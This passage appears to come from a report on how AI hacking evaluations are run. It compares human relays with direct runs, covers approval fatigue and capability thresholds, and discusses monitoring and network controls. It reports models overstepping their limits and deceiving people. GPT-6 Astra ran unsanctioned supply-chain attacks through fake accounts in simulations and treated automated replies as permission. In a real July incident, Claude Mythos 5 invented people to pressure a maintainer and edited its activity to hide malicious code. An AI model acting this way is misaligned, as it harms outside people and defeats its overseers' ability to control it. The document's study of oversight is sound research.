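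Some harness gains, however, depend on removing the person. ARTEMIS ran up to eight sub-agents at once, and one person relaying commands could not have kept up with them. Ten-hour runs and repeated attempts are also much easier without someone copying and pasting. Task trees, better notes and command checking would all work with a person relaying commands, so automation should not be credited with gains from better planning.

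In 2024, Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, warned of an "evals gap", in which models that fail without tools or careful prompting often succeed with a better setup. METR, another evaluation organisation, found the same year that on some agentic tasks, changing the setup made much more difference than changing the model version. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) describes both as background to a survey of 18,574 papers that test language models. The two effects were closer in size in the 2026 web results, where moving GPT-5 from Pi to Codex added 17 points and replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.5 in Codex added 25.

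Gringras and Salahshoor found that many papers leave out the details needed to separate these effects. Their survey covers medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, not hacking in particular. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of the test. Of those about models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% stated whether it was on. In the V2 comparison, the specialised harness beat plain Codex by five points or lost to it by four, depending on that one setting.

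## Does the person in the middle oversee the model or only slow it down?

Replacing a human relay with software speeds up a test, but it also removes someone who might have stopped a harmful command. How much safety this costs depends on whether the person was really overseeing the model. Oversight requires a person who

- understands what a command will do,
- has time to judge it,
- may refuse it,
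- has a reason to refuse harmful commands, and
- sometimes does refuse one.

Actual refusals matter because someone can have the knowledge, time and authority to refuse a command and still approve every one. But a record with few refusals is hard to interpret, because a careful approver would refuse as rarely as a careless one if the agent behaved well. Henke, for example, very rarely refused a command while approving AutoPentest's work. The surest way to tell whether an approver is careful is to insert a harmful command and see whether they stop it.

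### Who is in a position to refuse?

A relay instructed to run everything, like Deng and colleagues' certified testers, fails this test by design. The instruction keeps the person's skill out of the score but takes away their power to refuse. In practice, most relays would probably stop and ask someone before wiping a server that other people were using. A good protocol would list the commands that warrant stopping to ask, which would make the relay an approver for those commands.

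| Person | Understands the command | Has time to judge it | May refuse it | Has a reason to refuse harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict relay in a test | Usually, if an expert | Yes | No | Yes |
| Helper | Usually | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approver | Usually, if an expert | Depends on the number of requests | Yes | Yes |
| Attacker who relays | Often not, if a beginner | Yes | Yes | Only if it also hurts the attacker |

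An approver has the authority that a relay lacks, but may have to make hundreds of decisions in a session. A helper makes fewer decisions because one instruction can cover many commands, but this also means that a helper whose agent runs its own commands may not see most of them until they have run.

When the person in the middle is the attacker, having them run the model's commands does nothing to prevent misuse. A criminal who asks a chatbot how to break into a hospital's network and runs the commands it gives could refuse any of them, but doesn't want to.

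An attacker who relays a model's commands may still block actions they don't want. Someone trying to copy a database quietly has good reason to refuse a command that would crash the server or attack an unrelated company. A beginner might not recognise such a command, so this protection is weakest among the attackers who most need a model's help.

### What professional testers do

In a survey of professional penetration testers published in *Beyond Automation* in November 2026, 86.8% of the 159 respondents who used language models said that their work with the models still required some human intervention. This included 69.2% who intervened at key decision points, 14.5% who intervened frequently and 3.1% who did so continuously. In addition, 74.8% reported substantial checking of the model's assessments, exploits and suggestions before building on them.

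The researchers circulated an anonymous questionnaire through public security communities and by word of mouth, and received 167 valid responses. About 62% of respondents worked in security, and the median respondent had three years of hands-on experience. Nearly all responses (95.8%) came from internet addresses in mainland China. The respondents chose to take part, so they may be more interested in AI than other testers. They also described their own diligence, which people tend to overrate.

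The same researchers' controlled study gives some idea of how well such checking works. The 20 participants who used a model submitted 411 candidate findings, and expert reviewers rejected 25.5% of them as unsupported by the evidence or not distinct from other findings. The reviewers rejected about 19% of the findings from the 20 participants without AI. The model therefore made the reports only somewhat less reliable, but it roughly tripled the number of claims that someone had to check.

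Testers also want to stay involved for reasons that have little to do with the model's skill. 85% of respondents said they would still keep a person involved even if a model could do all the technical work alone. Of those, 65.5% cited control of risk and safety boundaries, more than any other reason. One respondent said their team had slowed down full automation because it was too dangerous.

People who delegate the most to the model are the most likely to report that it strays beyond the permitted scope or safety limits. Of the 60 respondents who mainly gave the model a goal and let it plan and act under supervision, 43.3% named this as one of their most common problems. In the other groups, which kept more control over each step, the figure ranged from 5.6% to 25.9%.

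### Steering is not the same as restraint

Much of this human intervention makes the attack more effective. Two Israeli security companies, Wiz and Irregular, built ten scenarios from well-known incidents, such as exposed databases and badly configured cloud services. CTech's *Wiz and Irregular find AI can crack complex targets* reports that agents solved nine of the ten when they had a specific objective, sometimes for a few dollars an attempt. When they had to find their own target in a broad environment, they solved fewer, and each successful break-in cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. Some agents divided their effort among many routes, and others kept trying variations of a method that had already failed.

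The "human guidance" credited in that report's headline consisted of choosing the target. Nobody had to approve the commands, so the study is evidence that people make agents more effective, but not that people control them.

Newer models also need less direction once they have a target. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Gooding describes how OpenAI gave its model GPT-6 Astra a web browser to attack, along with the source code and up to 64 subagents. Human experts supervised safety and confirmed the results, but OpenAI did not let them suggest ideas or direct the work. Astra found previously unknown flaws and broke out of the browser's protective sandbox in 29 hours. The test version turned out to lack some of the public version's protections, so Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours.

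OpenAI's setup gave the experts a safety role without letting them improve the score. A relayed run could do the same by letting the person relaying commands refuse dangerous ones but not suggest better ones, as long as the refusals follow a written rule and are logged.

In the controlled study in *Beyond Automation*, people steered the model more often than they restrained it. The researchers counted 1,131 interventions by the 20 participants who used a model. In 544 of them, the person specified a target, a method or a next step, and in 243 the person limited or stopped what the model was doing. (One intervention could count as both.)

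About 202 of the 243 restrictions came when people stepped in without being asked. When the model paused for an answer, people restricted it only 6.7% of the time, approved a proposal 26.7% of the time and gave it directions 53.3% of the time. Part of this difference is unsurprising, because someone who interrupts a running model often wants to stop something. Still, a person who watches the work seems to restrain the model more than one who only answers its questions.

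Even so, these people did not keep the model within its scope, which is the list of systems it had permission to attack. Fifteen of the 20 participants with a model went out of scope at least once, compared with two of the 20 without one. The group with a model made 505 out-of-scope attempts, and the group without one made eight. Four participants made 87% of the 505, but 11 others also went out of scope.

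Working alone, the model made 73 out-of-scope attempts in its only run, and 16 of the 20 people who used it had fewer. Their median was 5.5. People probably did restrain the model, but one run is a weak basis for comparison, and the four worst sessions each had more attempts than the model made alone.

Two sessions show how much the person's answer matters. In one, the participant explicitly ruled out some out-of-scope targets that the model had identified, and the model left them alone. In the other, the participant picked an out-of-scope network from the model's suggestions. The model later identified the network as outside the original scope but continued because the participant had approved it. That approval was worse than no answer, because it gave the model a reason to override the written rule.

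On paper, these participants met the conditions for oversight, with experience of penetration testing, a written scope, eight hours and full power to stop the model. But one instruction can set off more commands across several targets than a person can follow. The researchers therefore recommend technical limits, such as a network gateway that blocks any address outside the scope.

### How often people refuse

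Users of general coding agents face the same decisions far more often, and their record is worse. Claude Code used to ask for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

Most of a coding agent's commands are harmless, so an approval rate of 97% doesn't prove carelessness. People also reject plans because they prefer a different approach, so a rejection doesn't always mean that the user saw a danger. But the contrast suggests that people pay more attention to a few large decisions than to a constant stream of small ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", where people stop looking closely at what they approve.

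Anthropic tested whether people reviewing a model's permission requests would refuse a clearly dangerous command. It paid 1,053 testers to take part in what they knew only as a coding study, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one request with such a command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of the planted commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

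Someone who refused 3% of requests at random, the rate among ordinary Claude Code users, would also stop 3% of dangerous commands. Testers early in a session did much better than that. After 50 requests, they did only slightly better. (They were not the same people as the ordinary users, so the comparison is rough.)

The study supports a product that Anthropic wanted people to adopt, an "auto mode" in which software reviews each command instead of the user. The testers also worked in a practice environment, with none of their own files at risk, so a penetration tester who could lose a client would probably be more careful.

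But an approver also has a harder job in a penetration test than in a programming session, where a command that copies a password file stands out. In a penetration test, that command may be what the client is paying for. The approver has to know whether the machine is in scope and whether the command could knock it offline, which may not be obvious from the command's text.

An approver usually gets more than one chance to refuse, and the pass@k formula works for refusals as well as for successful attacks. If an attack needs ten recognisably dangerous commands, a refusal rate of 13.6% gives a 77% chance of stopping at least one, and a rate of 5% gives a 40% chance. These chances are too high if the approver has stopped reading, because then all ten commands will get through. The refusal may also come after the command that did the damage.

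Software did much better on the planted commands. Auto mode blocked 89.0% of them, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. But Anthropic had made these commands clearly dangerous, and people may contribute more when a command is dangerous only because of something the software doesn't know. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

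Besides fatigue, oversight can be weakened by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's judgement in place of one's own. Psychologists have studied it since the 1990s in settings such as aircraft cockpits. An approver may read a command carefully and still approve it because the model seems competent. The bias can also lower a test score, and may have done so in the controlled study when one participant stopped after the model's output indicated that no routes were left.

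### Few decisions, all by the attacker

We can learn little about safety from the number of decisions left to people unless we know who makes them. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to spy on about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. By Anthropic's estimate, the model did 80% to 90% of the work, and people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. These included whether to move from scanning to breaking in, and which data to take.

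Most of the legitimate testers in the survey also stepped in mainly at key decision points. The spies had the knowledge, time and authority to refuse, but they wanted the attack to succeed. Their checking helped the attack, because Claude sometimes overstated what it had found or reported stolen logins that did not work, and someone had to catch these mistakes before the attack could continue.

The campaign also suggests that having a person relay commands adds little control. The attackers kept the few decisions that affected the outcome and had software enter the commands, though they could have continued entering each one by hand if that had helped them control the operation.

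### Would a relay have stopped GPT-6 Astra?

Running a model without a person in the middle does lose some oversight, as tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) show. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test from before the model's public release. AISI asked Astra only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous activity. Other language models simulated Astra's environment, so nothing it did reached a real system.

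A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that the real target uses. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra completed such attacks in 29.2% of runs, against projects outside its task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did, though AISI gave GPT-5.5 a smaller set of tests.

In a typical run, Astra chose an outside software project and wrote malicious code for it. It then submitted the code for review through fake accounts. Sometimes it first built trust with harmless contributions, or posted supportive comments from other fake accounts. In some runs it argued against correct security reviews.

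Some of these steps would have looked more suspicious to a relay than others. Reading about an outside project looks like research, and sending it a useful fix looks helpful. Only a relay who understood the code would recognise that Astra was wrong to dispute a security review. But a relay would probably notice the fake identities, because they would have to fill in each registration form with an invented name and then log in as that person to praise the code. They would be less likely to notice if Astra put all of this into one script, because they would then type only a single line to run a long file.

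The difference between a relay and an approver matters most when the person notices a problem. A strict relay would still have to go ahead, because the instruction to run everything would have left them no say over the commands they typed.

Astra also gave an approver many chances to refuse. It often asked for permission before attacking, but the only reply was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that no human had written it. Gooding cites figures from an earlier account of the tests in OpenAI's documentation for the model. In cases AISI had selected as more likely to lead to violations, Astra tried to ask permission 81% of the time and went ahead with only automated replies 27% of the time.

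A person answering these requests could have refused them. The tests don't show whether Astra would have obeyed, because nobody ever refused. The closest evidence comes from tests with clearer instructions. In the ten scenarios most likely to trigger the behaviour, AISI told Astra that anything not listed was out of scope, and complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. In the earlier tests, explicitly prohibiting internet access cut the behaviour from 60 of 499 runs to 2 of 500. A firm refusal would therefore probably work most of the time, but not always.

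Astra may also have behaved worse because it noticed that the setting was simulated. A person relaying its commands would also have had to judge what was real, and might have got it wrong too.

### The July incident

Something similar had already happened outside a simulation. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 direct runs of a hacking challenge by seven models in July 2026. AISI had left internet access open so the agents could download tools, and had again turned off the developers' filters. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

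In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

That maintainer was the only person in the episode who clearly provided oversight. They could read the code, had time to review it, controlled what went into the project, and had good reason to keep malware out. They also resisted social pressure, which few people who approve a coding agent's actions face. But they were the target of the attack, and AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

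The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but AISI's staff noticed it only on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. AISI then stopped every run within about an hour. Someone relaying each command could have seen the first fake account as the agent created it. They might also have spotted one of the causes, a mistake in the prompt that in some runs led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the intended scope.

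But the model's explanations might have misled the relays. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the evaluation in simulation and found that Mythos 5 frequently concluded that the people it was targeting were part of the test, and gave invalid reasons. A relay in a hacking test knows that most of the network is fake, so a confident statement that the maintainer is fake too would sound plausible.

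Asking the model directly might have worked better than reading its reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. A person in the loop could ask before the first message to an outsider. Software could ask too, but something would then have to act on the answer.

None of these tests included a relay, so we can only guess what one would have done. Researchers could test this with a version of Anthropic's planted commands, mixing the unsanctioned steps from these runs into an ordinary relayed session with no real internet connection. They could tell half the relays to run everything and the other half to stop anything out of scope. If the second group stopped only 13.6% of the unsanctioned steps, a relay would be a poor safeguard even with the power to refuse.

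Direct runs can regain much of the lost oversight without putting someone back at the keyboard. After the incident, AISI began adding tighter controls on which parts of the internet an agent can reach and monitoring that can flag or block actions during a run. A network that allowed only the target and an approved store of tools would have blocked the fake accounts no matter how tired or trusting the staff were. It would also make the test less realistic, since a real attacker can use the whole internet.

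### What is delay worth?

Even a person who approves everything slows an attack down, which limits the number of targets much more than it protects any one of them. At the in-person CTF's pace of 23 seconds per command, relaying a 500-command attack takes just over three hours, which would deter few attackers. Thirty targets would need 15,000 commands and 96 hours, or 12 eight-hour days of copying and pasting, while software could attack all thirty at once.

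Attackers can also share the work. Ten relays could finish the same thirty targets in less than a day and a half. That costs more in wages, and each extra person might make a mistake or talk to the police, but a well-funded group could accept both the expense and the risk.

Delay can give defenders time to respond once they know about an attack. AISI needed about an hour to contain the July incident after it found the malicious code. In that time, a person relaying commands at 23 seconds each could have entered only about 157 more, while many copies of an agent could have run thousands. Delay helps much less before anyone has noticed the attack. Slow activity can even be harder to spot among ordinary traffic, and careful attackers sometimes slow down on purpose.

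The larger weakness is that anyone who wants more speed can automate the relay. The coding agent in RAND's re-test solved each hacking challenge in under an hour, and such agents are ordinary commercial products. Even people with no criminal motive stop approving each action when it gets tedious. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

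Offering a model only through a chat window doesn't solve this, because a short program can copy text between the window and a terminal. A developer can slow an attacker more reliably by limiting how many messages an account can send, as the hourly cap on ChatGPT did during Henke's relayed runs. The limit applies whether a person or a program sends the messages. But an attacker can open several accounts, or run a model with downloadable weights, whose pace the developer can't control.

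Delay is easier to enforce in a laboratory's own tests, where the testers decide who runs the commands. People seem to judge a few large decisions more carefully than many small ones, so a test could run ordinary commands directly and pause only when the model tries to contact a new system, create an account or message someone outside. In a run of 5,000 commands, ten five-minute pauses would add 50 minutes, while relaying every command through a person would add 32 hours.

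## What do these gaps mean for capability thresholds?

A developer sets a capability threshold by writing down a level of ability and committing to stronger safeguards, or some other step, if tests show that a model has reached it. If a relay slows the model down during a test, or a helper coaches it, the developer may make the wrong decision about whether to take that step.

Thresholds began as voluntary company policies, but they now influence the law. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, such policies served as a foundation for the EU AI Act and for state laws in California and New York.

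### How a threshold decision works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes two ways a model can reach the Critical threshold for hacking. The first is to find previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them without human intervention. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal".

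In August 2026, OpenAI decided that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical threshold. Without waiting to finish testing, it tightened security around the model, paused internal work that did not meet the new rules, and set up monitors to read the model's reasoning and interrupt risky actions.

"Cannot rule out" is a much lower bar than "has reached". If a company adds safeguards only when a test proves that a model has crossed a threshold, a weak test delays them. If the company adds safeguards unless its tests rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, a weak test shouldn't exempt the model from them, as long as the company recognises how weak the test is.

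Anthropic's first policy was stricter, according to GovAI. The company tied each capability level to required safeguards and promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place before a model reached the next level. It substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), includes rules for publishing risk reports and having outsiders review them. A risk report can also rest on weak tests, but a reviewer with enough access can check how the company ran them.

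### Helping people or acting alone

Some cyber thresholds describe what people could do with a model's help, and others describe what the model could do alone. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had one of each. The September 2025 version has a single cyber level, for help with high-impact attacks. The threshold in Amazon's 2025 framework is substantial help to a moderately skilled attacker, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking. Anthropic's 2025 policies listed cyber operations as a capability to be investigated but set no formal threshold.

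| Threshold | Level of ability | Concerns | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical | New exploits or attacks on hardened targets, without a person's guidance | Acting alone | Direct runs on hardened targets |
| OpenAI, High | Removing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations | Mostly acting alone | Direct runs, many at once |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Automating opportunistic attacks on organisations with limited security | Acting alone | Direct runs on weakly defended networks |
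| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe harm | Helping people | Uplift study |
| Amazon, 2025 | Substantial help to a moderately skilled attacker | Helping people | Uplift study with people at that level |

A relayed run is an especially poor test of OpenAI's High level, because a person typing every command is the kind of bottleneck that the threshold is about.

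An uplift study needs human participants, but they should have the tools real attackers would have. RAND gave participants chatbots in its trial, and its re-test suggests that an agent would now be more realistic.

The difference between the two kinds of threshold shrinks as models improve. If an agent can finish an attack after someone types one sentence, anyone who can start it and get past its safeguards gains that ability. A strong result in a direct run is therefore also evidence of uplift, but uplift isn't evidence that a model would do well in a direct run.

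### Two ways to misjudge a model

Suppose a developer sets a threshold at a 50% success rate. In the earlier invented example, a slow relay lowers the eight-hour score from 83% to 36%, so the developer would wrongly conclude that the model was below the threshold. Human help can cause the opposite error. GPT-4o passed 50% on AutoPenBench only with a person's help, so that score would not show that it had crossed a threshold for acting alone.

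A developer who underestimates a model's offensive capability may release it without the safeguards it needs. Overestimating that capability leads the developer to spend money on unnecessary safeguards and may keep a useful tool from network defenders.

A test with a person in the middle can still provide good evidence, depending on the person's role and the result:

| Result | Strict relay | Informed helper |
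|---|---|---|
| The attack succeeds | Strong evidence that the model could do it alone | Weak evidence, because the helper may have supplied the crucial idea |
| The attack fails | Weak evidence that the model couldn't do it, because delay or lost output may have stopped it | Stronger evidence that the model couldn't do it, unless the helper misled it |

So a developer should take a success in a strictly relayed run seriously, but shouldn't treat a failure as reassurance.

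Even a direct run can fail for a reason unrelated to the ability in question. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on an industrial control system, and the model didn't finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* cautions that this doesn't necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems, because the model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections. Shah's (2026) *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a newer version solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts a month later.

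### Safety margins

A developer can allow for underestimates by acting before a model's measured score reaches the threshold:

$$S + m \ge T$$

where $S$ is the score, $T$ is the threshold and $m$ is the safety margin. The trouble is that the margin may have to be very large. GPT-5's scores on the XBOW web challenges ranged from 40% to 77% depending on the harness. A developer who wanted to cover that whole difference would need a margin of 37 points, so a threshold of 80% would apply to any model that scored at least 43%. It would be better to use a strong harness in the first place, and add a smaller margin for whatever the testers might still have missed.

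A margin can also apply to the developer's certainty. Let $p$ be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, $L$ the cost of missing this, and $C$ the cost of adding safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary. Adding the safeguards has the lower expected cost if

$$pL > (1-p)C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

If missing a dangerous model would be 20 times as bad as taking an unnecessary precaution, the developer should take the precaution once $p$ passes 1/21, or about 5%. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" standard follows the same reasoning without the numbers.

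Models also improve between tests. GPT-5 scored 27% on a CTF exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI responded by planning as though each new model could reach the High threshold. Even a 40-point margin would not have covered the increase over those three months.

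The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks for a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation and for later improvements in the model. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It also has rules about elicitation. Companies that sign must use state-of-the-art methods to avoid underestimating a model, including when the model might deliberately underperform. They must match the elicitation that realistic attackers could manage, and give the model tools and a harness like those it would have in use. (OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for the four dangers that the code singles out, one of which is cyber offence.)

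### Matching the attackers' effort

Testers should match likely attackers, which requires knowing what those attackers use. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers were using agent frameworks built for testing defences, along with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. A tester who copies commands out of a chat window therefore has worse tools than some criminals.

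Testers also have less time than attackers. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI had four days in November to test the model before its release. A well-funded group can spend months adapting a harness to one target. Even good testers therefore need some margin. The rule works best for less ambitious attackers, whose budgets a laboratory can easily match.

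*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the December 2025 assessment that quotes one developer's promise to match real attackers' resources, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and gave them between 8% and 35%. A company that adopted the best practices already in the others' frameworks would have scored 52%. The scores cover risk management as a whole, so a low score doesn't prove that a company's hacking tests are weak. They also measure written policies, and a company could test its models better than its policy requires.

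### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues judged in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks without people. According to TechInformed, the report describes agents running irrelevant commands, losing track of the state of an attack, and failing to recover from simple errors.

That judgement was reasonable at the time. AISI tested such attacks with The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps. Three successes in ten is not reliable, so the report's wording was still accurate. By May, a newer version of the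 model had finished in six of ten attempts.

The Last Ones had weak defences and a route that the AI Security Institute (AISI) had planted for the attacker to find. Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, has no planted route. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a test of whether a model can find and exploit its own path through a network that experts had reviewed for security.

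Zero Energy represents a fictional company that does sensitive research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separately managed groups of Windows machines, one each for the company's offices, administrators and researchers. Internal traffic is signed or encrypted, administrators have a dedicated workstation, and security software runs on the machines. The model started with a computer on the network but no login. AISI gave it only the goal of recovering the scrambled form of the password for the research group's main administrator account, which would let it control that group.

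| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault ended a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run early. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in a row don't prove that it would always succeed, but a model with a success rate below 78% would have had less than a 5% chance of achieving them. The February judgement no longer holds, at least for networks without active defenders.

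### Does the result show that the models are Critical?

AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the relevant part of the threshold covers devising and carrying out new attacks from a high-level goal.

The evidence is strongest on whether the attacks were new. The models formed hypotheses about the network's protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this in its earlier ranges. The evidence on human guidance is also good because the models had none, although their goal of recovering one particular password was rather specific.

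It is less clear whether the models carried out the attacks from start to finish. A mistake in the range's router let them send traffic that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could reach internal systems without first breaking into the machines on its edge. AISI describes this as starting from an assumed compromise, as if someone had already got in. The next version of the range will test starts from outside and inside the network separately.

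The "hardened" systems also lacked some protections. AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login secrets, because it didn't work well on the simulated machines. This could have made the task easier, since the goal was to recover a password. The systems also lacked updates from September onwards, which put them more than two months behind when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra. Many real companies take longer than that to install updates, but a company that is unusually careful with its research might not.

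These problems weaken the result but don't overturn it. OpenAI had also reached its own conclusion before AISI published anything. In August, almost four months earlier, it acted on the possibility that Astra was Critical, and by launch it had rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical. If it had waited for proof from a range like this one, it would have kept developing the model under weaker security.

### How a weaker test would have missed it

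AISI could have recorded a much lower score for GPT-6.2 Astra by setting a smaller token budget. The median of its 12 runs on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, so with the 50 million limit that AISI sets for its hardest CTFs, the model would have solved the range in at most half of them. With the 10 million that AISI gave some older models on The Last Ones, it might never have solved Zero Energy. The fastest run cost about $50, which suggests that even it used around 22 million tokens, assuming a typical price per token.

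Zero Energy is also long but winnable, so a human relay should matter there. If the median run needed one command a minute, it would use about 920 commands. At 23 seconds per command, the rate in the in-person CTF, the relay would add almost six hours, bringing the total to about 21 hours. One person would need more than 30 eight-hour days to relay 12 such runs.

The median and fastest times imply that the 12 direct runs took over 120 hours in total, so AISI must have run some of them at the same time to fit them into four days of testing. A human relay handling one run at a time could not have finished all 12 in that time, even working around the clock. A relayed version of the test would probably have ended with one or two unfinished runs, which someone could have read as a sign that the model was below the threshold.

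GPT-5.6 Sol may be a real case of this error. OpenAI rated it High, not Critical. Its failures on Zero Energy seem to support that rating, but AISI acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The failures are also hard to interpret because the range has no planted route, so nobody could list all the steps in advance and score how many Sol completed.

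Other tests suggest a smaller gap between Sol and Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the two on FrontierCyber, a set of tasks on real software and hardware. On challenges rated hard, success rose from 17% with Sol to 39% with Astra. Neither model solved any in the top category, Elite. Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the ratings are only a rough guide. A developer who had only seen Sol score zero on Zero Energy would have had no warning of what the next model could do there. Sol's 17% on the hard FrontierCyber challenges was at least a sign that it could sometimes solve difficult tasks.

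### Does a passive target overstate the danger?

Critics can fairly object that a well-equipped agent has an unrealistic advantage when it attacks a passive network. Zero Energy had automated protection, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to alerts. In The Last Ones, a model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. A real security team might have disconnected GPT-6.2 Astra long before the end of its 15-hour median run.

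AISI also tested the models with their safeguards off, but a release decision depends on the risk that remains with safeguards on. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% matter if attackers can keep rephrasing their requests, though attackers risk losing their accounts by doing so.

Experience outside the laboratory gives the objection some further support. Sceptics cited by Epoch AI, a research group, point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and that GPT-5.5's launch caused no catastrophe. The attacks the NCSC has seen since September exploited familiar weaknesses.

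But we can infer little from this evidence about models at the Critical level. The NCSC's attackers often used cheap open models, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with safeguards and extra checks on people who wanted wider access. The lack of disasters under those conditions doesn't show what would happen if someone stole the model or removed its protections. OpenAI's threshold also refers to hardened targets but doesn't require active defenders, so a model can meet the threshold as worded on a network that no one is actively defending.

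Zero Energy's network may have been harder to attack in some ways because it was small and had no cloud services or real users, which gave it fewer weak points than most companies have. Zorz also reports that better software, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could have improved the results, which AISI calls "a floor, not a ceiling". The test can therefore overstate the danger to a company with an alert security team and understate the danger to one with a badly maintained network.

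It also leaves the uplift thresholds partly open, because AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

### Tests with defenders

The best way to answer the objection is to add defenders to the tests. AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, and The Decoder reports that this work is under way. Irregular's shorter tasks already include evading detection.

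Testers using a defended range should run the same attack with and without a security team. The difference between the two scores would show how much protection the team adds. Testers should also record when the defenders first noticed the attack and how far the model had got by then, since a team that responds after the data has been stolen has prevented little of the harm. They should tell the model that detection matters, as a sensible attacker would, or it may fail through avoidable carelessness.

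Speed becomes more important once someone is looking. Suppose, for example, that defenders have a 10% chance of catching an intruder in each hour. The chance of staying hidden for $h$ hours is then

$$0.9^h$$

An attack as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would go undetected about 20% of the time. For GPT-6 Astra, whose median run took 42.6 hours, the figure would be about 1%, although both models solved the passive range every time. If a relay stretched GPT-6.2 Astra's attack to 21 hours, its chance of going undetected would fall to about 11%. A relay could therefore hide nearly half of the model's ability in a defended test, even one with no time limit.

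The real effect could be smaller. Defenders often detect attackers by particular actions, such as a burst of failed logins, and a human relay doesn't change the number of those actions. Running the defended test at two speeds would show whether detection depends on how long the attack takes or on the actions themselves.

### What to report beside a score

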